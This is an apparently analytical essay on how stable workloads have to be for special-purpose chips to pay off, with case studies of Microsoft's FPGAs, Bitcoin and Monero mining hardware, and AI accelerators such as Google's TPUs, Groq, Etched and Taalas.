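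The loading time rarely matters, because a few seconds are irrelevant for a job that changes every few months. It does matter when several jobs take turns on one chip. Putnam and colleagues rejected swapping parts of a large design in and out while it ran because it was too slow.

Compiling designs for reconfigurable chips slows engineers down. If each compile takes four hours, an engineer can make about two attempts in a working day, so fifty corrections take five weeks. A programmer can test fifty small software changes in a day or two. The five-week figure overstates the delay because engineers catch many mistakes in simulation before compiling. The developers of the chess computer Hydra had the same disadvantage when competing against programs that ran on ordinary PCs.

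Designing the circuit usually takes longer than any other step. Microsoft's engineers converted more than 30,000 lines of ordinary code by hand into Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Their FPGA version gave exactly the same results as the software, including its known bugs. When the ranking method changes, engineers may have to redo part of this work, even if the chip can load the new circuit quickly.

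The Catapult team avoided some circuit redesign by running part of the ranking job as software on the FPGA. The stage that changed most combines features using thousands of mathematical formulas, which differ greatly from one version of the ranking model to another. Building a circuit for each formula was impractical, so the engineers used the FPGA's blocks to build a 60-core processor designed for such formulas. A new formula then needed only a new program. The parts of the job that were stable enough got their own circuits.

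An FPGA therefore has a retooling time of weeks to months in practice. It suits work that changes too often for an ASIC but not so often that the engineers can't keep up. If the work changes every week, software is the only reasonable choice, though an FPGA that contains a processor can run that software.

### From search ranking to neural networks

Catapult's private network needed special cables, and a failed FPGA could affect its neighbours. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* describes a second version of the system that put each FPGA between its server and the ordinary data-centre network. Any server could then use idle FPGAs elsewhere, and the same chips could encrypt network traffic when they weren't ranking search results. Microsoft installed this version in its data centres worldwide.

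The company then used its FPGAs to run neural networks in Project Brainwave. Like Catapult's formula stage, Brainwave used a processor built from the FPGA's own blocks, which engineers could adapt to different number formats. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (2018) describes it running networks for Bing and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Project Brainwave* page, it improved both response time and throughput more than tenfold on one type of network for Bing, without grouping requests. The page doesn't specify the hardware it was compared with, so the figure is hard to compare with GPU results.

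Flexibility was a large part of the appeal of FPGAs for Microsoft. Doug Burger of Microsoft told AIwire (2017) that FPGAs let the company add new ideas quickly while matching or beating many ASICs for deep learning. Eric Chung, another Microsoft engineer, told The Next Platform that the company's workloads were very diverse, and that putting a GPU in every server would have increased power use and cost even where nobody used it.

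That advantage shrank as neural networks came to rely on large amounts of matrix multiplication, for which Nvidia's GPUs had tensor cores. *LUTMUL* (2024) reports that tensor cores are widening the performance gap between FPGAs and GPUs in deep learning. It proposes narrowing the gap by doing multiplications in an FPGA's lookup tables as well as in its fixed multipliers. By contrast, *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025), a survey of hardware modelled on nerve cells, says FPGAs can generally outperform CPUs and GPUs. Both can be right, because GPU makers have built circuits for the matrix arithmetic of mainstream AI but not for the less common networks in the survey.

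### FPGAs in 2025 and 2026

Intel bought Altera, one of the two main FPGA makers, for about $16.7 billion in 2015. In April 2025 it agreed to sell 51 percent of Altera to the investment firm Silver Lake, valuing the whole company at $8.75 billion (Intel 2025). The sale closed that September. Altera had revenue of $1.54 billion in 2024 and an operating loss of $615 million, most of it from accounting charges left over from the 2015 acquisition. Without these and some other charges, it had an operating profit of $35 million, about 2 percent of revenue.

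The fall in value is imperfect evidence about FPGAs, since Intel was selling assets to repair its finances. Investors may also think more highly of Altera now. In September 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera prepares IPO that could raise over $2 billion* reported plans for a stock market listing, and KSL's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera confidentially files for US IPO* reported days later that Altera had filed for one.

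FPGAs are still common where a buyer needs few chips, expects changes, or has to react very quickly:

- Makers of telecoms equipment can ship it before a standard is final and correct the circuits later.
- Trading firms use FPGAs to respond to market data without waiting for software, and no single firm needs enough chips to justify an ASIC.
- Chip designers load unfinished ASIC designs onto FPGAs to test them before paying for manufacture.
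- Armed forces buy radar and radio systems in small numbers and keep them for a long time, during which the signals they have to handle change.

FPGAs in AI data centres now mostly work beside the main processors. Altera says their tasks include preparing data, networking and coordinating AI systems.

### Between two cheaper options

Designing for an FPGA costs less than designing a custom chip because many customers share the cost of creating the FPGA, but each customer also pays for switches and blocks that a custom chip wouldn't need. Suppose an FPGA costs $1,000 and a design for it costs $2 million, while an ASIC costs $50 to make and $30 million to design. If one ASIC replaces one FPGA, the ASIC is cheaper beyond about 29,000 units. If the ASIC is three times as fast and replaces three FPGAs, the threshold falls to about 9,500 ASICs. Stable, high-volume jobs therefore tend to move from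 FPGAs to ASICs, as Bitcoin mining did.

Customers who need fewer chips, or whose work is less stable, can often use a GPU instead. GPUs waste some energy processing instructions, but they have dense fixed arithmetic circuits, and far more people know how to program them than know how to program FPGAs. This leaves FPGAs with jobs that are too small or changeable for an ASIC and that a GPU handles badly, such as work with strict time limits or many different operations on the same data.

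Even some of those jobs stay on CPUs for lack of engineers. Putnam and colleagues considered programming the biggest obstacle to using FPGAs widely in data centres, because specialists had to write hardware code and tune it by hand. They hoped better tools would change this, and expected that compiling a program into a mixture of hardware and software would be commonplace within 10 to 15 years. Engineers can already describe circuits in languages closer to ordinary programming, but compiling still takes hours and the switches still take up area on the chip. Better design tools could also help ASICs. If AI models shorten ASIC design as much as OpenAI claims they did for its Jalapeño chip, FPGAs will lose part of their head start.

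## Cryptocurrency mining with fixed and changing algorithms

Between 2009 and 2013, Bitcoin miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs, then to ASICs. Other cryptocurrencies pay for much the same kind of work but use algorithms meant to keep ordinary computers competitive. The developers of one of them, Monero, have changed its algorithm several times to shut out specialized machines. Mining therefore comes close to a controlled comparison between tasks that stay the same and tasks that people deliberately change. The comparison is imperfect because some coins pay far more than others and so attract more effort from chip designers.

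### Mining as repeated guessing

Mining depends on a hash function, which turns any data into a number of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the number to the data. Bitcoin uses the hash function SHA-256. A miner collects recent transactions into a block, adds a number called a nonce, and hashes the block's header twice. If the result is below a target, the miner wins the block and a reward in new bitcoins. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

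A lower target takes more attempts to meet. Every 2,016 blocks the network adjusts the target so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, however many machines are mining. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) reports that by July 2017 each block took more than two billion trillion attempts.

Faster machines don't increase the total reward, so each miner gains only at the expense of the others. Taylor calculates that the difficulty grew by 13.7 percent every two weeks on average, so a machine earned 57 percent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Inefficient chips become obsolete sooner in mining than in most jobs, because an old mining machine eventually uses more electricity than its earnings pay for, while an old office computer still does useful work.

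### From CPUs to ASICs in four years

The table gives the energy that miners needed for a billion attempts at each stage.

| Hardware | When it appeared | Joules per billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | January 2009 | 4,000–9,000 |
| GPUs | September 2010 | 210–300 |
| FPGAs | June 2011 | 45–50 |
| First ASICs, 130 nm | January 2013 | 7.6 |
| BitFury ASIC, 55 nm | mid-2013 | 0.8 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9, 16 nm | on sale in 2017 | 0.1 |
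| Recent ASICs on general sale | mid-2020s | under 0.02 |

*The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) gives the lower CPU figure, and *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies* (2022) gives the higher one. CPU figures vary with the processor and the mining program. Even with the lower figure, a recent ASIC uses about 200,000 times less energy than a CPU.

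FPGAs were the least successful of the four kinds of mining chip. They used as little as a fifth of the energy that GPUs did, but GPUs were cheaper for the same speed because gamers bought them in huge numbers. An FPGA took a year or two to save enough on electricity to cover its higher price, and ASICs arrived before most FPGAs had done so.

Bitcoin's algorithm had been the same for four years by the time ASICs appeared, but for the first two years mining earned almost nothing. A bitcoin was worth $0.08 in July 2010 and $1 in April 2011. Once the price rose, ASICs were developed quickly. Three people in China founded ASICMiner in July 2012, raised about $160,000 from investors online in August, and showed photographs of their first chip in December. By February 2013 their machines were mining. Developing a chip usually takes two to three years, but this one was small, repeated the same simple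 circuit, and used transistor technology several generations old.

*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how enthusiasts organized and paid for this new industry themselves, and produced machines orders of magnitude better than anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could offer. One company, Butterfly Labs, took orders in June 2012 and planned to ship in November, but its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected. The company had to redesign its machines and needed nearly a year to clear the backlog, while the early profits went to others.

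From then on, ASICs competed with other ASICs. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) finds that the energy efficiency of the best mining hardware doubled about every ten months over the preceding decade, including the jumps from one kind of chip to the next. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that most of the later gain came from better transistors. Design still mattered, though. BitFury's hand-optimized 55-nanometre chip used less energy than two rivals' 28-nanometre chips, and the company's head start helped put both rivals out of business.

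Progress has slowed since. According to Bitcoin News' *Bitmain's 1.16 PH/s Bitcoin Mining Beast*, machines that use less than 0.02 joules per billion attempts, about a fifth of what the S9 uses, are now widely available. The machine in the title makes 1.16 million billion attempts a second, as many as 86 S9s.

### Why SHA-256 suits a fixed circuit

SHA-256 runs through 64 rounds of simple steps. Each round adds 32-bit numbers, combines others bit by bit, and rotates some of them, which means shifting their bits so that any pushed off one end reappear at the other. A CPU needs an instruction for every rotation, while a custom circuit needs no logic for it because the designer can run the wires to different positions. The calculation needs almost no memory, and the chip doesn't have to output anything until it finds a winning number.

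The rounds of each attempt have to happen in order, but the attempts are independent. Designers therefore gave each round its own hardware and arranged the rounds like an assembly line. On each clock tick, every attempt moves one stage along and one attempt finishes. ASICMiner's first chip ran at 330 million ticks a second and completed one attempt per tick. A CPU core running at 3 billion ticks a second and making 5 million attempts a second spends 600 ticks on each one. Its caches, scheduling and branch prediction are designed for irregular programs and don't help with mining.

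### Memory as a defence

To try to keep ASICs from taking over, designers of later cryptocurrencies made each mining attempt use a lot of memory, where custom circuits have the least advantage.

Litecoin uses an algorithm of this kind called scrypt. *Scrypt Mining with ASICs* (2022) compares a theoretical ASIC that makes 10 million attempts a second on 300 watts with a GPU that makes 804,000 on the same power and a CPU that makes 95,000 on 84 watts. The paper calls this a thousandfold gain in speed over CPUs, but its figures for a modern CPU give a factor of about 105. The ASIC would use about 12 times less energy per attempt than the GPU. On SHA-256, ASICMiner's chip used 40 times less than a GPU with much newer transistors. So if the theoretical design is realistic, scrypt narrowed the gap between ASICs and GPUs but still left ASICs with a large advantage.

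Ethereum's algorithm, Ethash, relied on memory much more heavily. Each mining attempt read 64 pieces of 128 bytes, about 8 kilobytes in total, from random places in a dataset of more than a gigabyte, which was too large to fit on the processor. A graphics card that can read 256 billion bytes a second therefore can't make more than about 31 million attempts a second, however fast its arithmetic is. GPUs already have fast memory because games need it, so to outperform them, the designer of a special-purpose chip had to find a better way of connecting memory.

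Some companies built ASICs for Ethash, Ethereum's mining algorithm. TechInsights' *SunLune Technology Jasmier X4 Ethereum Miner ASIC XMC 40nm CMOS Process* analyses one whose makers joined the logic directly to memory. Its 40-nanometre transistors would have been badly outdated for Bitcoin, where ASICs had reached 16 nanometres by 2015, but transistors weren't the bottleneck on Ethash. People were still mining Ethereum on graphics cards at large scale when the network stopped using mining in September 2022, seven years after its launch, whereas ASICs had made GPUs unprofitable for Bitcoin within about a year of their introduction.

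### Monero's changes of algorithm

Monero first used CryptoNight, a memory-heavy algorithm meant to favour CPUs. In March 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, an ASIC for mining Monero. Cryptonewz (2018) reported that the developers would respond with an emergency software upgrade in April. They changed the algorithm just enough that the X3's circuits would calculate the wrong answers. CriptoNoticias reported that Riccardo Spagni, then Monero's lead developer, criticized Bitmain for announcing a machine that clearly would not work after the upgrade.

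TweakTown's *Monero hard fork successful, miners rejoice* reported that the hash rate, the number of attempts per second by all miners, fell sharply after the upgrade. Some of the drop may have come from ordinary miners who hadn't updated their software. But Bitmain had announced the X3 only weeks before, so such a large drop suggests that somebody had already been mining with ASICs in secret.

The developers changed the algorithm again in October 2018 and March 2019. At a meeting that month, one participant said that a single entity had gained most of the hash rate before the developers had set a date for the latest change, according to Monero's *Overview and Logs for the Dev Meeting Held on 2019-03-24* (2019). The changes were less than five months apart, so if the entity was using ASICs, somebody had designed, manufactured and installed them in that time. Nobody had seen the machines,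 but another participant explained that a steep rise in the hash rate while the coin's price stays the same probably means more efficient hardware has arrived. That is reasonable evidence of new hardware, though some of it could have been FPGAs.

Small changes to a narrow algorithm kept specialized chips out of mining for a few months at most. Diego Salazar, a Monero contributor, told The Cryptonomist that repeated changes were unsustainable, and that they decentralized mining only by concentrating trust in the developers who kept making them.

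### RandomX

Monero adopted a different approach, RandomX, at the end of November 2019. Each attempt runs programs that the computer generates at random, instead of one fixed calculation. Howard Chu, who came up with the idea of using random programs, told FXStreet (*Monero XMR recent hardfork introduces anti-ASIC mining algorithm*, 2019) that an ASIC designer would have to "basically reimplement an entire CPU".

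In each attempt, the miner hashes the block with a nonce and uses the result to generate a program of 256 instructions, which mix whole-number arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and branches. The computer runs the program 2,048 times, reading and writing a small working memory sized to fit a CPU's caches and reading from a dataset of about 2 gigabytes. The outcome determines the next program. After eight programs, the miner hashes the final state and compares the hash with the target. Each attempt takes about 4.2 million instructions.

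RandomX needs the parts of a CPU that a specialized circuit normally leaves out. The chip has to fetch and decode instructions because nobody knows them in advance. Caches and scheduling are useful because RandomX's programs read memory constantly.

A chain of eight programs also stops miners from picking the easy ones. According to the RandomX design document, the running times of random programs vary widely, so a miner could otherwise skip the slow ones or build a simple chip that handled only some instructions. A chip that could run half of all programs would have a one in 256 chance of being able to run all eight in a chain, and the miner would have to start the chain to find out whether the chip could finish it.

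FPGAs do badly at RandomX because they can't change circuits fast enough. Each program runs for about a quarter of a millisecond on an eight-core AMD processor from 2019. RandomX's main author, who uses the name tevador, points out that an FPGA takes tens of seconds to load a new circuit. Nobody can prepare the circuits in advance, because there are 2⁵¹² possible programs. An FPGA can still imitate a CPU with its lookup tables, but it is then much less efficient than a real one.

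### Machines built for RandomX

Chu predicted in June 2019 that CPUs would keep their lead over ASICs for at least three to five years, according to *Inside Monero's 'Last Ditch Effort' to Block Crypto Mining ASICs*. In September 2023, a little over four years later, Bitmain began selling the Antminer X5 for RandomX. Spagni said it was really a board with several CPU chips, not an ASIC, and that the chips were based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any chip maker can use. According to Bitmain, its successor, the Antminer X9, went on sale in December 2025 at $5,600, with delivery from July 2026. *Bitmain Antminer X9 1MH*, a page by the seller MillionMiner, describes the X9's processors as custom RISC-V cores built for RandomX.

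The table compares both machines with ordinary processors. The CPU figures come from tests by one of RandomX's developers, SChernykh, in *RandomX v2 testing*.

| Machine | Attempts per second | Power | Joules per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer X5 | 212,000 | 1,350 W | 6.4 |
| Antminer X9 | 1,000,000 | 2,472 W | 2.5 |
| Intel Core i9-12900K (desktop) | 8,600 | 125 W | 14.5 |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X (desktop), full power | 27,200 | 285 W | 10.5 |
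| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, limited to 100 W | 19,900 | 100 W | 5.0 |
| AMD Ryzen 9 7945HX (laptop) | 19,700 | 62 W | 3.1 |

The X5 had no clear lead over CPUs in energy efficiency. *ASIC Bitmain Antminer X5*, from the mining pool Kryptex, says the X5 matches 30 Intel i9-10900K processors on about a third of their power, but AMD's processors are much better at RandomX than Intel's, and some use less energy per hash than the X5. The X9 uses about a quarter as much energy per hash as a 9950X at full power and about a fifth less than the laptop chip. Its real lead is somewhat larger, because the CPU figures leave out memory, power supply and the rest of the computer. When tevador tested an older AMD chip, the processor drew 88 watts and the whole PC, including a graphics card, drew 140.

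The X9 probably uses between a quarter and a half as much energy per attempt as a well-chosen PC. ASICMiner's first Bitcoin chip beat GPUs by a factor of 40 with far older transistors. The X9's price advantage is clearer. It costs $5.60 for each thousand attempts per second, while Kryptex's *AMD Ryzen 9 9900X* gives $24.10 for a desktop processor, not counting the rest of the computer.

According to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, Monero's developers responded again on 25 March 2026 by releasing version 2.0 of RandomX, three months after the X9 went on sale and before any had shipped. Programs now have 384 instructions instead of 256, and each attempt involves 53 percent more work. In SChernykh's tests, the 9950X at full power slowed down by only 1.5 percent, probably because it had spent part of its time waiting for memory and could now use that time for the extra work.

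A machine without such spare capacity would slow down in proportion to the extra work. If that were true of the X9, it would need about 3.8 joules per thousand attempts, while the AMD laptop chip needs 3.7 under the new version, so the X9 would lose its energy advantage over the chip itself. This is a worst case for Bitmain, because SChernykh tested only CPUs and the X9 may have some spare capacity too. The change also hurts some owners of ordinary computers, since a 2015 Intel laptop processor lost 24 percent of its speed.

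### Changing a narrow job and varying a broad one

Bitcoin and scrypt mining fit the rule that special-purpose chips take over a job that stays the same. Ethash fits less well, because most of the job was reading memory. Even with a fixed algorithm, mining has to pay enough to justify designing a chip. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion that alcazar started notes that attempts to design algorithms resistant to GPUs or ASICs have mostly failed, and suggests that RandomX may have held up only because mining smaller coins stopped being worth a chip designer's time.

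The earnings and pool shares on WhatToMine's *Bitmain Antminer X9* imply that all Monero miners together earn roughly $140,000 a day, while Bitcoin miners were already earning about $4.5 million a day in July 2017. But market size can't be the whole explanation, because specialized machines apparently took over Monero mining in early 2019, when Monero was worth much less than it is now and its algorithm was still narrow.

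Before RandomX, Monero's algorithm changed from one upgrade to the next but was a single fixed calculation in between, and a maker of specialized chips who missed one version could build for the next. RandomX stayed the same for over six years, but each mining attempt ran eight new programs. This variety protected CPUs for much longer than the upgrades had, because it limited how much specialized chips could gain, while the upgrades limited only how long the gain lasted (the workload lifetime).

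Monero's developers can also change the mining algorithm because nobody needs the answers it produces. A hash proves that a miner has done some work, so any calculation will do if it is hard to perform and easy to check. A weather service can't change the physics it has to simulate to suit its computers. An adversary in a game or a conflict, however, often has some freedom to choose which problems the other side must solve.

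### Agreement, secrecy and security

Changing the algorithm works only if the people who run the network accept it. Ethereum's developers discussed two ways of countering ASICs, but the network adopted neither. One proposal, which Ethereum lists as stagnant, would have made small changes to Ethash so that existing ASICs no longer worked on it. The other, *EIP-1057*, described an algorithm called ProgPoW that used almost every part of a GPU, much as RandomX does with a CPU.

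Developers can also respond only to machines they know about. According to CriptoNoticias, a Monero contributor claimed on Reddit that Bitmain had probably mined with the X5's chips since about 2021 and sold them once they were no longer profitable. This is unproven, but miners do have an incentive to keep a new machine secret, because they can collect the early profits without giving developers a reason to change the algorithm. The same contributor thought the X5 was no more efficient than a machine with Ryzen processors. If he was right, RandomX had still kept the X5 from gaining an efficiency advantage over general-purpose chips.

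Supporters of fixed algorithms think it is a mistake to keep out specialized hardware. Someone who controls most of a network's hash rate can reverse their own recent payments. To attack Bitcoin this way, they would need a huge number of machines that can do nothing else, and the attack would probably reduce the value of both the coin and the machines. An attacker who uses CPUs can rent them, or use them for other work afterwards. Mugglehead's *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat* reports a similar argument from Joel Valenzuela of Dash, a rival cryptocurrency. After a mining pool called Qubic became the largest on Monero's network, he warned that the episode was a serious matter for any coin mined on general-purpose hardware.

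The argument for mining on CPUs is about who owns the machines. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) that a handful of entities control a very high share of Bitcoin's hash rate because ASIC makers have built large mining farms. ASICMiner's founders entered the business partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only ASIC supplier and controlling the network.

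The X9 exposes Monero to both dangers. The pool shares on WhatToMine imply that the whole network makes about 5.8 billion attempts a second. About 5,800 X9s could match that. They would cost around $32 million at list price, and a single company makes them. Matching the network with Ryzen 9900X processors would take almost 300,000 of them and cost about $140 million for the chips alone.

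## Custom chips against GPUs for AI workloads

AI workloads vary more than Bitcoin mining, whose hash function never changes, and less than Monero mining, in which a processor runs thousands of new random programs a second. Developers release new neural networks every few weeks, but nearly all of them spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A chip designer can build circuits for that and leave everything else to software. Some companies have built much more than matrix multiplication into their circuits, and one has made a chip that runs a single network.

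### Multiplying matrices in a systolic array

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training sets the weights, and inference is the use of the trained network. The weights of a layer form a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit, so most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the inputs by this matrix.

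In a layer with two inputs and two units, suppose the first unit has the weights 1 and 3 and the second has 2 and 4. If the inputs are 5 and 6, the first unit's total is 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and the second's is 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. A second pair of inputs, 7 and 8, gives 31 and 46. The two pairs take eight multiplications, and for each one an ordinary processor would read numbers from its registers and write a result back.

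A systolic array avoids most of this traffic. It is a grid of multipliers in which each cell holds one weight and connects only to its neighbours. On every clock tick, a cell takes an input from the left and a running total from above. It multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the total, and passes the total down and the input to the right. The second input of each pair enters the grid one tick after the first, so it meets the right running total.

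| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The four answers, in bold, come out of the bottom row. The array read each input from memory once and used it twice, and the running totals never went back to memory. In a 256 by 256 grid, each input is used in 256 multiplications after one read. Since reading a large memory takes far more energy than arithmetic on small numbers, this saves a lot of power. Half the cells in the table are idle, but a long stream of inputs would keep nearly all of them busy.

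### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare servers. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres. They began a rush project to build an inference chip, with a target of ten times a GPU's performance per dollar. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which Google designed, built and installed in 15 months.

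The tensor processing unit, or TPU, had a systolic array of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers and could do up to 92 trillion operations a second. It had no caches or branch prediction, and its control circuits took up 2 percent of the chip. It had about a dozen instructions, and a single one could keep the array busy for thousands of clock cycles. The customized video encoder used the same approach, with each instruction starting hundreds of operations.

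The chip couldn't train networks. Training changes the weights by tiny amounts, and 8-bit whole numbers are too coarse for that, so Google bought GPUs for training.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with the Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using in its data centres in 2015. They ran six networks that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. It did 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU and 83 times as much as the CPU, or 16 and 34 times as much when the host server's power is included. On individual networks, the TPU ranged from no faster than the GPU to 60 times as fast.

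Because users were waiting for the answers, one network had to answer 99 percent of requests within 7 milliseconds. GPUs work best on large groups of requests, which that limit ruled out. The GPU therefore reached 37 percent of its top speed on that network, while the TPU reached 80 percent of its own.

The engineers who measured these gains had also built the chip, but they disclosed weaknesses in the comparison. All the published CPU results used floating-point numbers, because fast 8-bit code takes a lot of work to write and the engineers had written it for only one of the networks. If 8-bit code had sped up every network as much as it did that one, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in energy efficiency would have fallen from 83-fold to about 24-fold. Nvidia's later P40 GPU could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak, though at more than three times the TPU's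 rated power.

Four of the six networks couldn't use the TPU's full speed because they spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The chip averaged about 21 trillion operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving it the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled its performance, but they had left that memory out to save time.

Their figures also show that designers can easily misjudge the workload. At the main computer architecture conference of 2016, all nine papers on neural network chips concentrated on convolutional networks, which were popular for recognizing images, but these made up only 5 percent of the work on Google's TPUs. LSTMs, a kind of network for speech and text that transformers have since largely replaced, made up 29 percent. The TPU could run all these networks because its designers had fixed only the matrix arithmetic that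 the networks share.

The project had started with FPGAs, but the engineers dropped them when they proved slower than GPUs. The FPGAs in Microsoft's Catapult project had 3,926 multipliers each, a seventeenth as many as the TPU. To get the most from an FPGA, an engineer also had to describe a circuit in Verilog, while the TPU ran short programs written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. For this job, a chip with fixed circuits and a good compiler was easier to adapt than one with changeable circuits.

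### How much each chip fixes

Today's AI chips differ mostly in how much of the job their designers have built into the hardware.

| Chip | What the hardware fixes | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Units for matrix arithmetic in certain number formats, beside programmable processors | A newer GPU, or AI methods with little parallel arithmetic |
| Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium | Large systolic arrays and the memory system that feeds them | Networks that spend little time on matrix multiplication |
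| Groq's chips | Small, fast memory on the chip, and a timetable for every operation that a compiler sets in advance | Models too large to spread economically over many chips |
| Etched's Sohu | The sequence of steps in a transformer | A successor to the transformer |
| Taalas's HC1 | One model's weights | A better model |

GPUs and TPUs have become more alike. Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs in 2017, and Google's TPUs have been able to train networks since the second generation, also from 2017. Amazon's Trainium is also a programmable chip built around systolic arrays, and it handles both training and inference.

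Independent comparisons of custom chips and GPUs are scarce. NVIDIA (2025) reported that its Blackwell GPUs had the highest performance and best overall efficiency in InferenceMAX, a set of independent tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. But that summary is Nvidia's own, and at launch InferenceMAX covered GPUs from Nvidia and AMD but no TPUs or Trainium chips. Nvidia also said that Blackwell produced ten times as much output per megawatt as its previous generation. If that held for most work, a custom chip ten times as efficient as one generation of GPUs would only match the next.

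Chips for language models are specialized further because these models put unusual demands on memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip usually has to use every weight. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights needs 8 billion bytes per token. A GPU that reads 4 trillion bytes a second from its external memory could therefore write at most 500 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. Its total output is much higher because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of many users.

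Groq avoided external memory by keeping the weights on the chip. Its first chip held only about 230 megabytes, so even the 8-billion-weight model needs about 35 chips. Cerebras, another chip company, makes a chip 57 times the size of a large Nvidia GPU, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it. Its advertised speed is one of the few that an outsider has checked. Cerebras promised 1,800 tokens a second with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Willison (2024) measured 1,833 on its public demonstration. This was one reading on a demonstration that Cerebras ran itself, and it doesn't show how much that speed costs.

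In June 2024, the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The company claimed that a server with eight of the chips would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B. That figure is a total for many users at once, so it can't be compared with the speeds above.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits. Its HC1, which it presented in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas's product page gives a speed of over 17,000 tokens a second per user. Taalas measured this speed and those of the Nvidia GPUs in its comparison chart itself, while the figures for Groq and Cerebras came from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. CNX Software (2026) describes the HC1 as about ten times faster than the Cerebras chip on a tenth of the power, and twenty times cheaper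 to build.

According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the chip can generate a million tokens for about $0.0075, while Cerebras charged $0.10 for the same model. Cerebras's figure is a price that includes overheads and any profit, so the gap in cost is probably smaller. For the much larger model DeepSeek-R1, Taalas has published only a simulation, in which a group of chips generates about 12,000 tokens a second for each user.

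The HC1's owner can change how much text its built-in model considers at once and can add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. But nobody can replace the model with a better one. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already in public use in August 2024, at least a year and a half before the HC1 appeared.

Taalas hopes to make up for this by producing chips quickly. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that making a chip for a new model takes about two months, compared with the usual two to three years from concept to factory. Most of the design probably stays the same from one model to the next. If a company uses a model for a year, a two-month wait leaves ten months in which the chip can save money. Hardware with this much fixed in place makes sense only if the maker can retool quickly, and it best suits customers who are happy to keep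 an older model because it does their job well enough.

### How stable the work is

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within a few years it dominated language AI. It still does almost a decade later, much longer than the two or three years it takes to design a chip. A designer who bet on transformers in 2019 would have done well. But the details of the architecture have kept changing in ways that affect hardware.

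One of these details is attention, the step in which a transformer compares each new token with earlier ones to work out which of them matter. The chip keeps a record of the earlier tokens in memory that grows with the length of the text. Developers have shrunk this record by sharing parts of it between comparisons, or by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. A programmable chip can run these variants with new software, but a chip with the original method wired in might not be able to run them.

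Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. A chip system running it must store all the weights but multiplies by only about a twentieth of them per token, so memory and the links between chips matter more than they did for older models. If the weights are part of the circuits, as in Taalas's design, most of those circuits would be idle for any given token.

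Number formats have changed too. The first TPU ran at half speed if either the weights or the data needed 16 bits instead of 8, and at a quarter of its speed if both did. Developers have since moved toward narrower formats, using 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers for some work. A chip without circuits for a narrower format can still do the calculation but saves little energy on the arithmetic.

In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs as two chips. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes separate designs for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). According to Quartz (2026), Google said it separated them because the two jobs were placing increasingly different demands on hardware as the use of AI agents grew. Quartz also says that every earlier generation used a single chip for both jobs, which isn't true of the first TPU. According to Aesop Academy (2026), the inference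 chip has three times as much on-chip memory as its predecessor, and Google claims up to 80 percent more performance per dollar on reasoning and mixture-of-experts models.

NAND Research's *Google Cloud* reports Google's claim that its new training chip delivers 2.7 times the performance per dollar of its previous TPU, Ironwood. Because the claim compares two TPUs, it doesn't show how TPUs compare with GPUs.

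In November 2026 Google added two more versions of its TPU. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in one year. A company of Google's size can keep up with changing workloads by running several chip projects at once. But each project has to start well before the chip is needed, so its designers have to guess what the workloads will be by then.

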